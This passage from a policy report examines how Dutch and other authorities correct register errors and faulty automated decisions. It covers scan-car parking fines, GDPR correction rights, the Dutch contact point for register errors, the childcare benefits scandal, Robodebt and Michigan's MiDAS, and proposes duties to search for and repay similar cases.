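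In 2005 a Dutch appeal court favoured a much simpler solution, a single administrative act cancelling all the penalties that resulted from the fraud. According to Romet's lawyer, the authorities never issued one.

### When a contractor handles the objection

The same vehicle agency, now known as the RDW, runs the national parking register that scan cars consult. Cities and parking apps supply the register's data on parking rights. In the scan-car study by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, six of the nine cities had contracted out parking checks, fine collection, the handling of objections and IT. The other three had contracted out only IT.

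Dutch law allows this because the contractor acts in the city's name. Both the fine and the answer to an objection are legally the city's decisions. This helps the motorist, who doesn't have to find out whether the city, a software supplier or the RDW lost her permit. She can object to the fine and, if necessary, take the city to court.

An objection doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the error. Suppose the city granted Ms Visser a new permit, but a software error kept it out of the national register. An employee of the contractor sees no permit there and fines her. When she objects, a colleague checks the same register and finds no permit either. To discover the mistake, the colleague would have to check the city's own permit system, which another company may run.

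The General Administrative Law Act bars whoever made a decision under delegated authority from also deciding the objection to it. The objection can still go to a colleague at the same company, but this is only a modest improvement because the colleague sees the same information and works to the same targets. A city could do better by requiring its contractor to check the original permit before rejecting an objection, and by having its own staff decide any case where the permit differs from the record the contractor used.

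The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that cities that hand over so much of the process lose some control over its safeguards but remain responsible for the results. If the contractor only cancels Ms Visser's fine, for example, the city may never learn that its permits aren't reaching the register, and the next fine will follow within days.

### What data protection law can correct

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay. The authority normally has a month to respond. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Deldits* (2025) that the right applies to public registers. The case concerned a transgender man whom a Hungarian asylum register listed as female. The court held that the authority could ask him for reasonable evidence but not for proof of surgery.

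Article 18 lets a resident demand that the city restrict the use of a disputed address while checking whether it is correct. The city may resist by citing an exception, such as the one for important public interests. If the request succeeds, it can prevent further damage before the dispute is settled.

Under Article 19, an authority that corrects data must tell every recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also tell the resident who those recipients are if she asks. Ms Visser should ask, because otherwise she may not know about an agency that has her wrong address but hasn't yet acted on it.

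A recipient of personal data can also have a duty to inform the source. In *Proximus* (2022), a man asked a Belgian telephone directory to remove his details, but they reappeared when his phone company sent its next update. The Court of Justice held that the directory had to inform the phone company, as well as the other directories to which it had passed the details. The case was about withdrawn consent, so it doesn't directly settle what a benefit office must do when it discovers an error in a population register. But it shows that if only the recipient corrects its data, the source's next update may undo the correction.

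None of these rights obliges a recipient to reverse a decision. The benefit office has to use Ms Visser's correct address once the city sends it, but the GDPR doesn't require it to repay the €800. Van Eck left data protection out of her study because, unlike an administrative court, it can't get a decision annulled. A resident who asks only for a correction may get it after her deadlines for objecting have passed.

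Article 26 of the GDPR looks more promising because it lets a person exercise her rights against any of the joint controllers, the organisations that together decide why and how to process personal data. They may divide the work among themselves, but none of them can refuse her request because another is responsible for handling it. Under Article 82, she can also claim all of her damages from any one of them that bears some responsibility for the harm. That organisation must then recover the others' shares itself.

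The agencies in a chain will often not be jointly responsible. The population office and the allowances office each process the address for their own tasks under their own laws. In 2024, the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which Belgium's official journal had published a company document containing personal data that should have been left out. It held that each body in such a chain is responsible for its own processing unless national law makes them jointly responsible. A legislature could therefore make a whole chain jointly responsible without changing the GDPR.

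The parking contractor, by contrast, normally processes data on the city's instructions, so the city is the controller and has to deal with the motorist's request.

### EU judgments on shared decisions

The Court of Justice has also ruled on decisions that two authorities make together. In *Oleificio Borelli* (1992), an Italian company applied for European funding to build an olive oil mill. The region of Liguria gave a negative opinion, and the rules barred the European Commission from granting the money without a positive one. The company sued the Commission, but the court said it had no power to review an Italian authority's opinion, and that a fault in the opinion could not make the Commission's refusal invalid.

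Under Italian procedure, the company could not challenge the opinion separately because it was only a preparatory step. The company therefore risked having no court that could review the opinion. The Court of Justice held that Italian courts must hear a challenge to such an opinion, even if their own rules did not allow one.

*R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (2020) concerned two people whom the Netherlands had refused visas because another EU country, Hungary in one case and Germany in the other, considered them a threat. The standard refusal form didn't name the objecting country or give its reasons. The court held that a refusal must identify that country and the specific ground for its objection, with the essence of the reasons where appropriate. It must also name the authority that can explain the remedies available there. Dutch courts could check that the Netherlands had followed the procedure, but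 only the courts of the objecting country could examine whether the objection was justified.

These judgments contain two principles that would be sensible in a purely Dutch dispute about a wrong address, although the judgments don't govern such a dispute. Some court must be able to examine every step that determines the outcome, and the decision letter to the resident must state where a decisive step took place. The Court of Justice used similar reasoning in *SCHUFA*, where neither the credit agency nor the bank would otherwise have had to explain a score.

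The Raad van State (2018), the Dutch Council of State, recommended something close to the second principle in its advice on digital government. It wanted decisions to state which data the authority had taken from other bodies. A line such as "address received from the city population register on 3 March" would have been enough to show Ms Visser where to begin.

The drawback of the EU judgments is cost. A visa applicant may need a lawyer in The Hague and another in Budapest, and a resident with five decisions based on one wrong address can hardly be expected to bring five cases. The judgments ensure that each part of the decision has a competent court, but they don't combine the parts into a single case.

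### The Dutch contact point for register errors

The Netherlands has an office that tries to correct errors involving several agencies. In 2019 the country's Court of Audit recommended a contact point for such errors, and parliament asked the government for one with authority. The Meldpunt Fouten in Overheidsregistraties (contact point for errors in government registers) opened in 2021 as part of RvIG, the national agency for identity data.

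According to RvIG's *Meldpunt Fouten in Overheidsregistraties* (2023), a resident must first approach the organisation responsible for the data, and can turn to the contact point for errors in government records if that fails. The contact point's staff investigate, contact the agencies where the error has had consequences, and keep the resident informed. The agencies remain responsible for correcting the data and the consequences.

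The memorandum to a draft bill, Internetconsultatie.nl's *Wijziging van de Wet digitale overheid*, describes a case that only somebody with an overview could have solved. Several residents brought their municipality the same letter from the national allowances office, saying they had lost an allowance. An employee noticed the similarity and alerted the contact point. The allowances office had mishandled a message about a municipal reorganisation and recorded some residents as having moved, which automatically changed their entitlement. Nothing in the memorandum suggests that the population register was wrong, so a resident who checked her entry there would have found the right address.

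The caseload remains small, although reports rose from 477 in 2021 to 1,152 in 2024, according to the memorandum. The contact point could confirm an error in a register in about 30 per cent of the 2024 reports, or roughly 350. Some of the others may also have been correct, because the contact point has limited means of checking them.

The contact point can't consult the population register, although many of the reports it receives concern data that pass through the register. Its staff therefore often can't tell whether the city entered the wrong address, the central system failed to send a change, or the receiving agency handled the change badly. The draft bill would give the contact point a legal basis for requesting access and for using citizens' national identification numbers.

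The bill would not let the contact point order a correction. Panteia's *Evaluatie Meldpunt Fouten in Overheidsregistraties*, a research firm's evaluation for the interior ministry, found that the contact point had no formal authority even to make recommendations to the agencies that keep registers. Some errors that people had hoped it could solve therefore remained. People who had used it were mostly positive about its staff, and the agencies generally cooperated. But few people know it exists, and Panteia warned that it might not have enough capacity if more did.

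The government had considered a correction office with the power to force a result. In 2016 the interior minister promised a study of the idea, and the consultancy Berenschot did the study. The office that opened five years later relies on persuasion instead.

Persuasion can work. ProDemos' *Uitwerking casus Nationale ombudsman voor docenten* (2022), a teaching case, describes a Mrs M. who kept receiving vehicle tax bills and fines. The agencies said they could only cancel them, so new ones kept arriving. The National Ombudsman then brought together the tax administration, the RDW and the fine collection agency. They discovered only at that meeting that the cause was false details someone had supplied when registering the vehicle.

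### Three ways to assign the work

The simplest arrangement for a resident would be to make one body responsible for correcting errors anywhere in the chain, most naturally the authority that made the decision that harmed her. The benefit office would not be allowed to send Ms Visser to the population office. It would have to restore her payment if she showed where she lived, get the record corrected itself and recover any cost from the city later. This would give the benefit office a good reason to complain about bad data, which now costs it very little money.

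But an authority can't always correct what it answers for. A benefit office has no power to change another city's register, and no agency can simply rewrite a court's judgment. The Dutch justice system has struggled to correct the records of some suspects registered under the wrong name because of identity fraud or data entry errors. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2026) of 867 such cases between 2014 and mid-May 2025. *Opvolging van signalen, meldingen en escalaties bij aanpassingen van registraties van tenaamstellingen* (2025), an investigation by the government auditors of the Auditdienst Rijk, found that the core problem with final judgments was uncertainty about legal powers. Making one agency responsible wouldn't remove that uncertainty.

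Correcting an error at the source avoids the difficulty, because the body that keeps a register already has the power to change it. It also takes little work, since one clerk can correct an address and the system that spread the error then sends out the correction. This is the best arrangement for errors that haven't yet led to a decision.

Correcting the source can leave old decisions in place, and it does not fix errors that arise elsewhere. In *Romet*, the vehicle agency corrected its register from 2004 onwards, but the earlier fines still stood. Van Eck found the same difficulty with annulled decisions in social security. Correcting the source also would not have helped the residents whom the allowances office wrongly recorded as having moved, because the mistake was in how that office had processed a message.

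A coordinating office is most useful when nobody knows where the error is, as in the ombudsman's meeting about Mrs M. and the case of the employee who noticed several identical letters. But a resident has to try the responsible agency first, so coordination comes late, and objection deadlines keep running. The office can only ask again if an agency refuses to act.

The authority that took the harmful decision should probably be responsible for repairing it, and the keeper of the register for correcting the data and passing on the correction. The deciding authority should also suspend collection while the two bodies establish the facts. The coordinating office would then step in only in the minority of cases where they can't find the cause or disagree about it. It should be able to set a deadline and, if the agencies miss it, bring the dispute before a single court. Van Eck's call for a "Kafka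 button" in every automated decision system, which is the title of an interview with PONT Data&Privacy (*Marlies van Eck*, 2021), suggests a similar need for a way out when the ordinary process has trapped someone.

This proposal would cost the deciding authorities money for errors they didn't make. A small municipality could have to repay benefits because of a national agency's mistake and then wait a year for reimbursement. The scheme would need a quick way for public bodies to reimburse each other, or authorities would have an incentive to doubt every resident who reported an error.

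### Evidence that could decide between them

The contact point could start by classifying the roughly 350 errors it confirms each year by where they arose, but it needs access to the population register to do this reliably. If nearly all began with a wrong entry in a register, most of the money should go to correcting errors there. If a large share arose when agencies sent or processed data, as in the municipal reorganisation, better correction of the registers would not fix them.

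It should also record what happened after each correction. The interior ministry's policy note on the bill, also published by Internetconsultatie.nl, suggests comparing the share of reports solved and the time they take. This comparison is useful only if "solved" means the same thing in every case. Ms Visser's address was corrected on 6 May, but if the allowances office didn't repay her until September, her case lasted until then. A fair measure would cover the time from her first report to the day the last agency revised its decision, the money she got back and the number of organisations she had to contact.

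A trial could compare the three arrangements if a group of agencies agreed to take part. The agencies would randomly assign confirmed errors to a single responsible authority, to correction at the source with automatic notices, or to a coordinator. A year of confirmed errors would give about 115 cases in each group. That is enough to detect a difference if one arrangement repaired every affected decision in 60 per cent of cases and another did so in 80 per cent, but too few to distinguish 60 per cent from 70 per cent with confidence.

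Agencies could test the technical obstacle with fictitious residents. They could enter these people in a test version of their linked systems with wrong addresses or incomes, run the automated decisions, and then correct the original errors retroactively. If the later decisions changed correctly, agencies would have little reason to fear retroactive corrections. If a housing allowance changed but a repayment demand based on it did not, they would know which connection to repair.

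## Whether a successful challenge is carried out and reaches others

Mrs Dorn, the invented tenant whose city counted her absent son's salary, got her money after she won in court. But the register still lists her son at her address, so the software could stop her support again. Tenants with the same kind of error who never appealed got nothing. To fix all of this, the city would have to correct the decision in her case, find and repay the other tenants, and change the system. The law gives residents fairly good tools for correcting their own decisions, but much weaker ones for getting other people repaid or the system changed.

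### Making a city comply with a judgment

An annulment needs little further enforcement, because the city no longer has a legal ground for keeping the money it collected. Delay is more likely when a court sends the case back for a new decision.

The European Court of Human Rights held in *Hornsby v. Greece* (1997) that the right to a fair trial includes having the judgment carried out. A British couple on Rhodes had won a court case against the refusal to let them open a language school, but the authorities did nothing to comply for more than five years. The Council of Europe wants national law to make the officials in charge personally liable, in disciplinary, civil or criminal proceedings, if they don't implement a ruling.

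National courts have different means of pressure:

- In Italy, the winner can return to the administrative court, which can appoint a commissioner to take the decision in the city's place.
- In the Netherlands, an authority that decides late owes the resident a daily penalty, up to €1,442, once she has sent a reminder and waited two weeks. A court can then set a deadline with a further penalty, commonly €100 a day up to €15,000.
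- In Germany, a court can fine an authority up to €10,000 for ignoring certain orders, and can do so repeatedly.

The Italian method is the strongest because the resident gets her decision even if the city does nothing. Fines can have almost no effect when the money stays within government. When Bavaria ignored a judgment about Munich's air quality, it paid the fines into its own treasury. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that German courts must consider detaining the responsible officials, but only if national law provides a clear enough basis.

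Penalties for delay also don't address bad decisions made on time. Interim orders protect residents while they wait, and damages can cover losses that a refund does not, such as the cost of recovering a towed car. None of these remedies requires the city to review other residents' cases.

An ombudsman can recommend changes that go beyond a single case. One motorist complained to Ombudsman Den Haag (2024) after The Hague fined him in December 2019, January 2020 and February 2020 because the scan car read the last letter of his number plate as R instead of H. The city eventually dropped all three fines, but cancelling a fine doesn't change how the software reads a plate, so a motorist might want a wider change as well.

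The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that some Dutch scan-car errors recurred for several years despite repeated objections. Its study reproduces a sample list of about 20 items that a city might require its parking contractor to report. The list includes the scan car's average speed, but not objections or how many succeeded. A city that relied on such reports could refund hundreds of motorists without noticing that they all had the same problem.

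### Orders and fines from regulators

A data protection authority can order a city to change a system for everyone. Whether it can also fine the city depends on the country, because Article 83(7) of the GDPR leaves fines on public bodies to national law.

| Country | Can the data protection authority fine a city? |
|---|---|
| Netherlands, Italy | Yes |
| France | Yes, although it can't fine the state |
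| Sweden | Yes, up to SEK 10 million |
| Ireland | Yes, normally up to €1 million |
| Poland | Yes, up to PLN 100,000 |
| Germany, Belgium | No, unless the public body competes in a market |
| Austria, Spain | No |

Finland's original 2018 data protection act also exempted municipalities. In all these countries the authority can still issue binding orders.

Italy's data protection authority fined Rome €800,000 in 2021 over personal data from its parking meters. Local taxpayers bear the cost of such a fine, including the people whose data the city mishandled, and the fine compensates nobody. An order with a deadline and a public follow-up inspection would usually do more for residents, though a possible fine gives the city a reason to comply.

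Article 99(8) of the AI Act also lets member states decide whether public bodies can be fined. Spain's government proposed in 2025 to reprimand them instead. For now, the choice matters mainly for prohibited practices, since the duties on cities that use high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

Some EU countries may not yet have a regulator to enforce the AI Act, although the deadline for designating one was August 2025. *EU's AI Act 'Teeth Pulled' by Digital Omnibus* (Callahan, 2026) reports that nine of the 27 member states had fully met this requirement by June 2026. This is weak evidence, because the article appears to be machine-written and gives no source for the count.

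### Why other people's decisions stay in place

A decision normally becomes final when the deadline for challenging it passes, even if it was wrong. Finality lets cities close their accounts and protects people who have relied on a decision. The Council of Europe holds that authorities should withdraw unlawful decisions, subject to interests that individuals have legitimately acquired. A child who has settled into a school has such an interest. The case for finality is weaker for a parking refund, which takes nothing from another resident.

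German social law goes furthest in helping people who missed the deadline for a challenge. An authority that wrongly refused someone a benefit must withdraw the refusal even after it has become final, and generally pay arrears for up to four years. German authorities may withdraw most other unlawful decisions but don't have to.

Dutch officials can reduce a wrong tax assessment, such as a parking fine, on their own initiative, but the motorist has no firm right to a reduction. This limit mattered in a dispute about the Dutch wealth tax. The Supreme Court ruled in December 2021 that the tax breached fundamental rights, and people with pending objections got money back. In May 2022 it held that people who had let their assessments become final weren't entitled to a refund.

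British benefit law sets an even more explicit limit, which also applies to the housing benefit that councils pay. Authorities can correct their own errors at any time, but if a court ruling in someone else's case shows that they misread the law, other claimants generally can't get arrears for the period before the ruling. The rule protects public budgets and makes each person's own appeal more valuable.

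### Three national systems that outlasted individual wins

#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration paid parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it chose which applications to check using a risk model that learned from past cases and included nationality as a factor. Officials then decided what to reclaim, following an all-or-nothing rule under which a parent who couldn't account for part of the costs could lose the entire year's allowance.

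Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000, the allowance covered €10,000, and the parents paid only €1,000 of the remaining €2,000. Officials could demand all €10,000 back. With a proportionate calculation, they would have reclaimed about €833.

Some district courts ruled for parents, but the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing rule on appeal. In March 2017, however, it ruled for a parent whose allowance was stopped during a fraud investigation into a childcare agency in Eindhoven. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, then advised her superiors to compensate the other parents in that investigation, but they didn't. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman also recommended compensation for more than 200 families, but the government did not agree to pay until an advisory committee reported in November 2019.

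Journalists and members of parliament continued to pursue the case in the meantime. The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. After the worst of the harm had passed, the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022.

The government promised each victim at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Many still had claims for further losses, and the government aimed to finish in 2027. Thousands of parents had gone to court over late compensation decisions. Palmen became the junior minister in charge of the operation in December 2024.

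#### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt, Australia's automated debt recovery scheme, compared people's benefits with their annual income from tax records, divided evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The government then demanded money back unless the person could prove otherwise.

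Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in five cases in 2017 that averaged income didn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal. Decisions at that level of the tribunal weren't published and didn't bind the department, so it kept using averaged income to claim debts from other people.

Two women supported by Victoria Legal Aid challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The government reduced Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero before the court could rule. It also dropped nearly all of Deanna Amato's debt, but she continued her case because she wanted interest on the tax refund it had seized. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and agreed to a court order declaring her debt unlawful.

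The government had demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million. It announced refunds in May 2020 and could repay most people without requiring them to apply, because it had a record of each debt. A class action brought another A$112 million in 2021. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million more, subject to court approval.

#### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

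Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a program called MiDAS in October 2013. When a claimant's data didn't match an employer's, the program sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't give a satisfactory answer within ten days, the program could issue a fraud finding against them without any human check. The agency then reclaimed the benefits and added a penalty of four times the amount.

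People who appealed to an administrative law judge could get the finding reversed, but each ruling applied only to that person's claim. Unions and claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that summer. It later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the program had made alone and found 93 per cent of them wrong. Including cases with some human involvement, the agency had falsely accused about 40,000 people.

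The state refunded around US$21 million by 2017. The agency had withdrawn its fraud finding against Grant Bauserman, who pursued a group claim for damages. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that such claims were possible, and the state settled for US$20 million. The settlement covered only about 3,000 people, and a judge approved it in 2024, about nine years after Bauserman sued.

### What cities can learn from the national cases

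Vinge and Fjaestad argue that the causes of most AI scandals lie in the institutions that managed the technology, not in the technology itself. The childcare scandal supports this, because officials and judges applied the harshest rule themselves. Their argument fits Michigan less well, because the program produced the fraud findings and nobody checked them. In all three cases, the authorities could correct one file and keep using the same method.

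Cities face the same difficulty, but usually on a smaller scale. A wrong parking fine costs about €80, much less than a year's childcare allowance, so few people would litigate for years over one. A town also attracts less press attention than a national agency, and a collective action may cost more than the fines are worth. But a councillor can question the responsible alderman directly, and searching through 40,000 parking fines is far easier than reviewing 40,000 families' finances.

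### Noordwijk's refunds

Noordwijk, a Dutch seaside municipality of about 45,000 people, expanded its use of a scan car in 2024. Councillors from the liberal party VVD asked how many fines were wrong. The reply, Gemeente Noordwijk's *schriftelijke vragen ig art 32 RvO inzake aantal bezwaarschriften P1* (2025), gave these figures:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | 10,174 | 40,895 |
| Fines that began with a scan | 5,119 | 40,895 |
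| Objections | 2,766 | 9,705 |
| Objections upheld | 1,912 | 7,101 |
| Upheld objections as a share of fines | 18.8% | 17.4% |

In 2023 an officer went to the car before issuing a fine, while in 2024 an employee decided from an office. The share of fines cancelled hardly changed, which is some evidence that remote checks did not make fines less accurate. But the number of cancelled fines almost quadrupled. At the national maximum charge of €78.80, the fines cancelled in 2024 would total about €560,000.

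The broadcaster NOS reported that thousands of people got their money back. This fits the 7,101 successful objections, some of which the municipality upheld out of leniency towards permit holders. The report doesn't show that the municipality repaid anyone who hadn't objected, and the reply to the councillors doesn't mention any search for such people. Drivers left about 31,000 fines uncontested that year.

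In 2,268 cases in 2024, almost a third of the successful objections, the driver had later produced a bank statement to prove payment. The municipality of Noordwijk considered this number striking and began an inquiry at its contractor, P1. There had already been 704 successful objections of this kind in 2023. If the municipality had investigated then, it might have prevented many of the 2024 cases.

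The records made patterns hard to find. P1 filed each complaint under a different name, so the municipality couldn't tell councillors how many complaints it had received. It could sort upheld objections by cause, but not fines.

Gemeente Noordwijk's *Programma van eisen* (2022) put one contractor in charge of enforcement, collection and objections, but all revenue went to the municipality, so P1 had no direct share of the fines. The municipality's own incentive was also weaker than it might seem. The cost estimate behind its 2025 charge, in Gemeente Noordwijk's *Verordening tot tweede wijziging van de Verordening parkeerbelasting Noordwijk 2024* (2024), includes €152,994 for objections and appeals, so motorists' fines help pay for correcting fines wrongly issued to others.

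### Two municipalities that went beyond individual objections

Heemstede, also in the Netherlands, repaid everyone it had charged for parking from 29 December 2023 to 15 February 2024. The municipality had no legal basis for the charges because the council had not properly designated the places where drivers had to pay. Jonker, a local journalist, reported that the mistake affected about €100,000 in parking fees.

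The local newspaper Heemsteder reported that people with a fine didn't have to do anything, because the municipality had their details and would write to them. Drivers who had paid at a machine or through an app had to fill in a form and attach proof, and staff at the public counter helped those who couldn't do so online. A city always has an address for the owner of a car it has fined, so it can't claim not to know whom to repay.

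In Haren, a village in the municipality of Groningen, councillors got a similar result without a court case. OOG Groningen's *Gemeente scheldt parkeerboetes in centrum Haren kwijt na onduidelijkheid* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 the alderman announced the municipality would waive recent parking fines in the centre. He accepted that new parking rules had caused too much confusion after a councillor described how business owners with expensive permits were still getting fines.

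Neither case involved faulty software, and both were easy to define by place and date. A software error may instead affect a few hundred fines scattered among 40,000. Cities may also define the affected group narrowly, as Gothenburg did when it offered a remedy only to children placed more than eight kilometres from home. Still, the two cases show that a city can repay people without requiring individual objections once it accepts that it made a mistake.

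### Whether authorities concede cases to avoid a precedent

Lawyers for claimants often suspect that an authority gives in when it expects to lose, so that no court can rule on the system. Robodebt is the best evidence for this. The government didn't appeal against Carney's rulings to the tribunal's higher level, which would have published its decision. It then cancelled Masterton's debt before a judge could consider the method. Whatever officials intended, hundreds of thousands of people had to wait longer for a ruling that could help them.

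In the childcare scandal, by contrast, the tax administration fought parents in court for years and mostly won, and the highest court's precedent was against the parents. More rulings would have helped them only if the judges had changed their minds sooner.

Cost and clear evidence can also explain many concessions. Noordwijk's budget for objections is roughly €16 for each one it received in 2024, far less than the cost of defending a fine before a judge. An employee who sees a valid bank statement should cancel the fine, and the driver is better off with a quick refund than with a precedent. English councils also choose not to contest many parking appeals. An adjudicator's ruling there doesn't bind other adjudicators, so avoiding a precedent can hardly be the councils' main reason.

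The claim is therefore convincing about the effect of concessions in Robodebt, less certain about the motive for them, and largely untested for cities. The effect alone justifies letting some cases continue after the authority concedes. German courts can still declare a withdrawn decision unlawful if the claimant has a legitimate interest, for example because the authority is likely to repeat it. Amato needed a claim for a small sum in unpaid interest to get a similar declaration.

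Researchers could test whether cities concede cases to avoid rulings that would affect other residents. For each challenge, they would record the strength of the evidence, whether the resident disputed the system or only her own result, and when the city conceded, if it did. The suspicion would look justified if cities conceded strong challenges to the system much more often than equally strong challenges to individual results, and mostly just before a hearing. It would look weaker if cities normally searched for similar cases after conceding.

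### A duty to search for similar cases

A legislature could require that search. When a city upheld a challenge because of a fault in its data, software or general rule, it would have three months to look for other decisions with the same fault. It would repay those affected without waiting for them to object. If it couldn't tell who was affected, it would write to everyone who might be and ask for evidence, as Heemstede did with drivers who had paid at a machine.

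In Noordwijk, the contractor could compare uncontested fines with payments for nearly identical number plates in the same zone at the same time. If this produced 1,500 likely matches, and checking each one and writing to the driver cost €5, the search would cost €7,500. If 1,000 of those drivers had paid for parking, they would get back almost €79,000 in total. A search would be poor value if the error were rare and staff could identify it only by reading every file, so the duty should allow a city to check a sample first.

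The strongest argument against this duty is that it might make cities less generous. If upholding an objection led to an expensive search for similar cases, an official might reject a doubtful objection or call the case a one-off. An outside auditor would therefore need to check a sample of both rejected and upheld objections. The duty should also exclude decisions made purely out of leniency, or a city that excused one driver for forgetting something might have to excuse every driver who did the same.

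For others to judge the results, cities would have to publish how many challenges succeeded and why, how long each refund took, how many similar cases the city found, and whether the same fault returned within a year. Recurrence matters most for judging whether a city has fixed the system itself. If Noordwijk had fixed the cause of the bank statement cases, there should have been far fewer of them in 2025.

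The Dutch interior minister has declined to call municipalities to account over their parking policy, according to Gemeente.nu's *(Onterechte) parkeerboetes door scanauto’s zijn primair verantwoordelijkheid van gemeenten* (2026), and is therefore unlikely to demand such figures. Councillors can ask for them instead, as they did in Noordwijk, and can write the reporting duty into the next contract.
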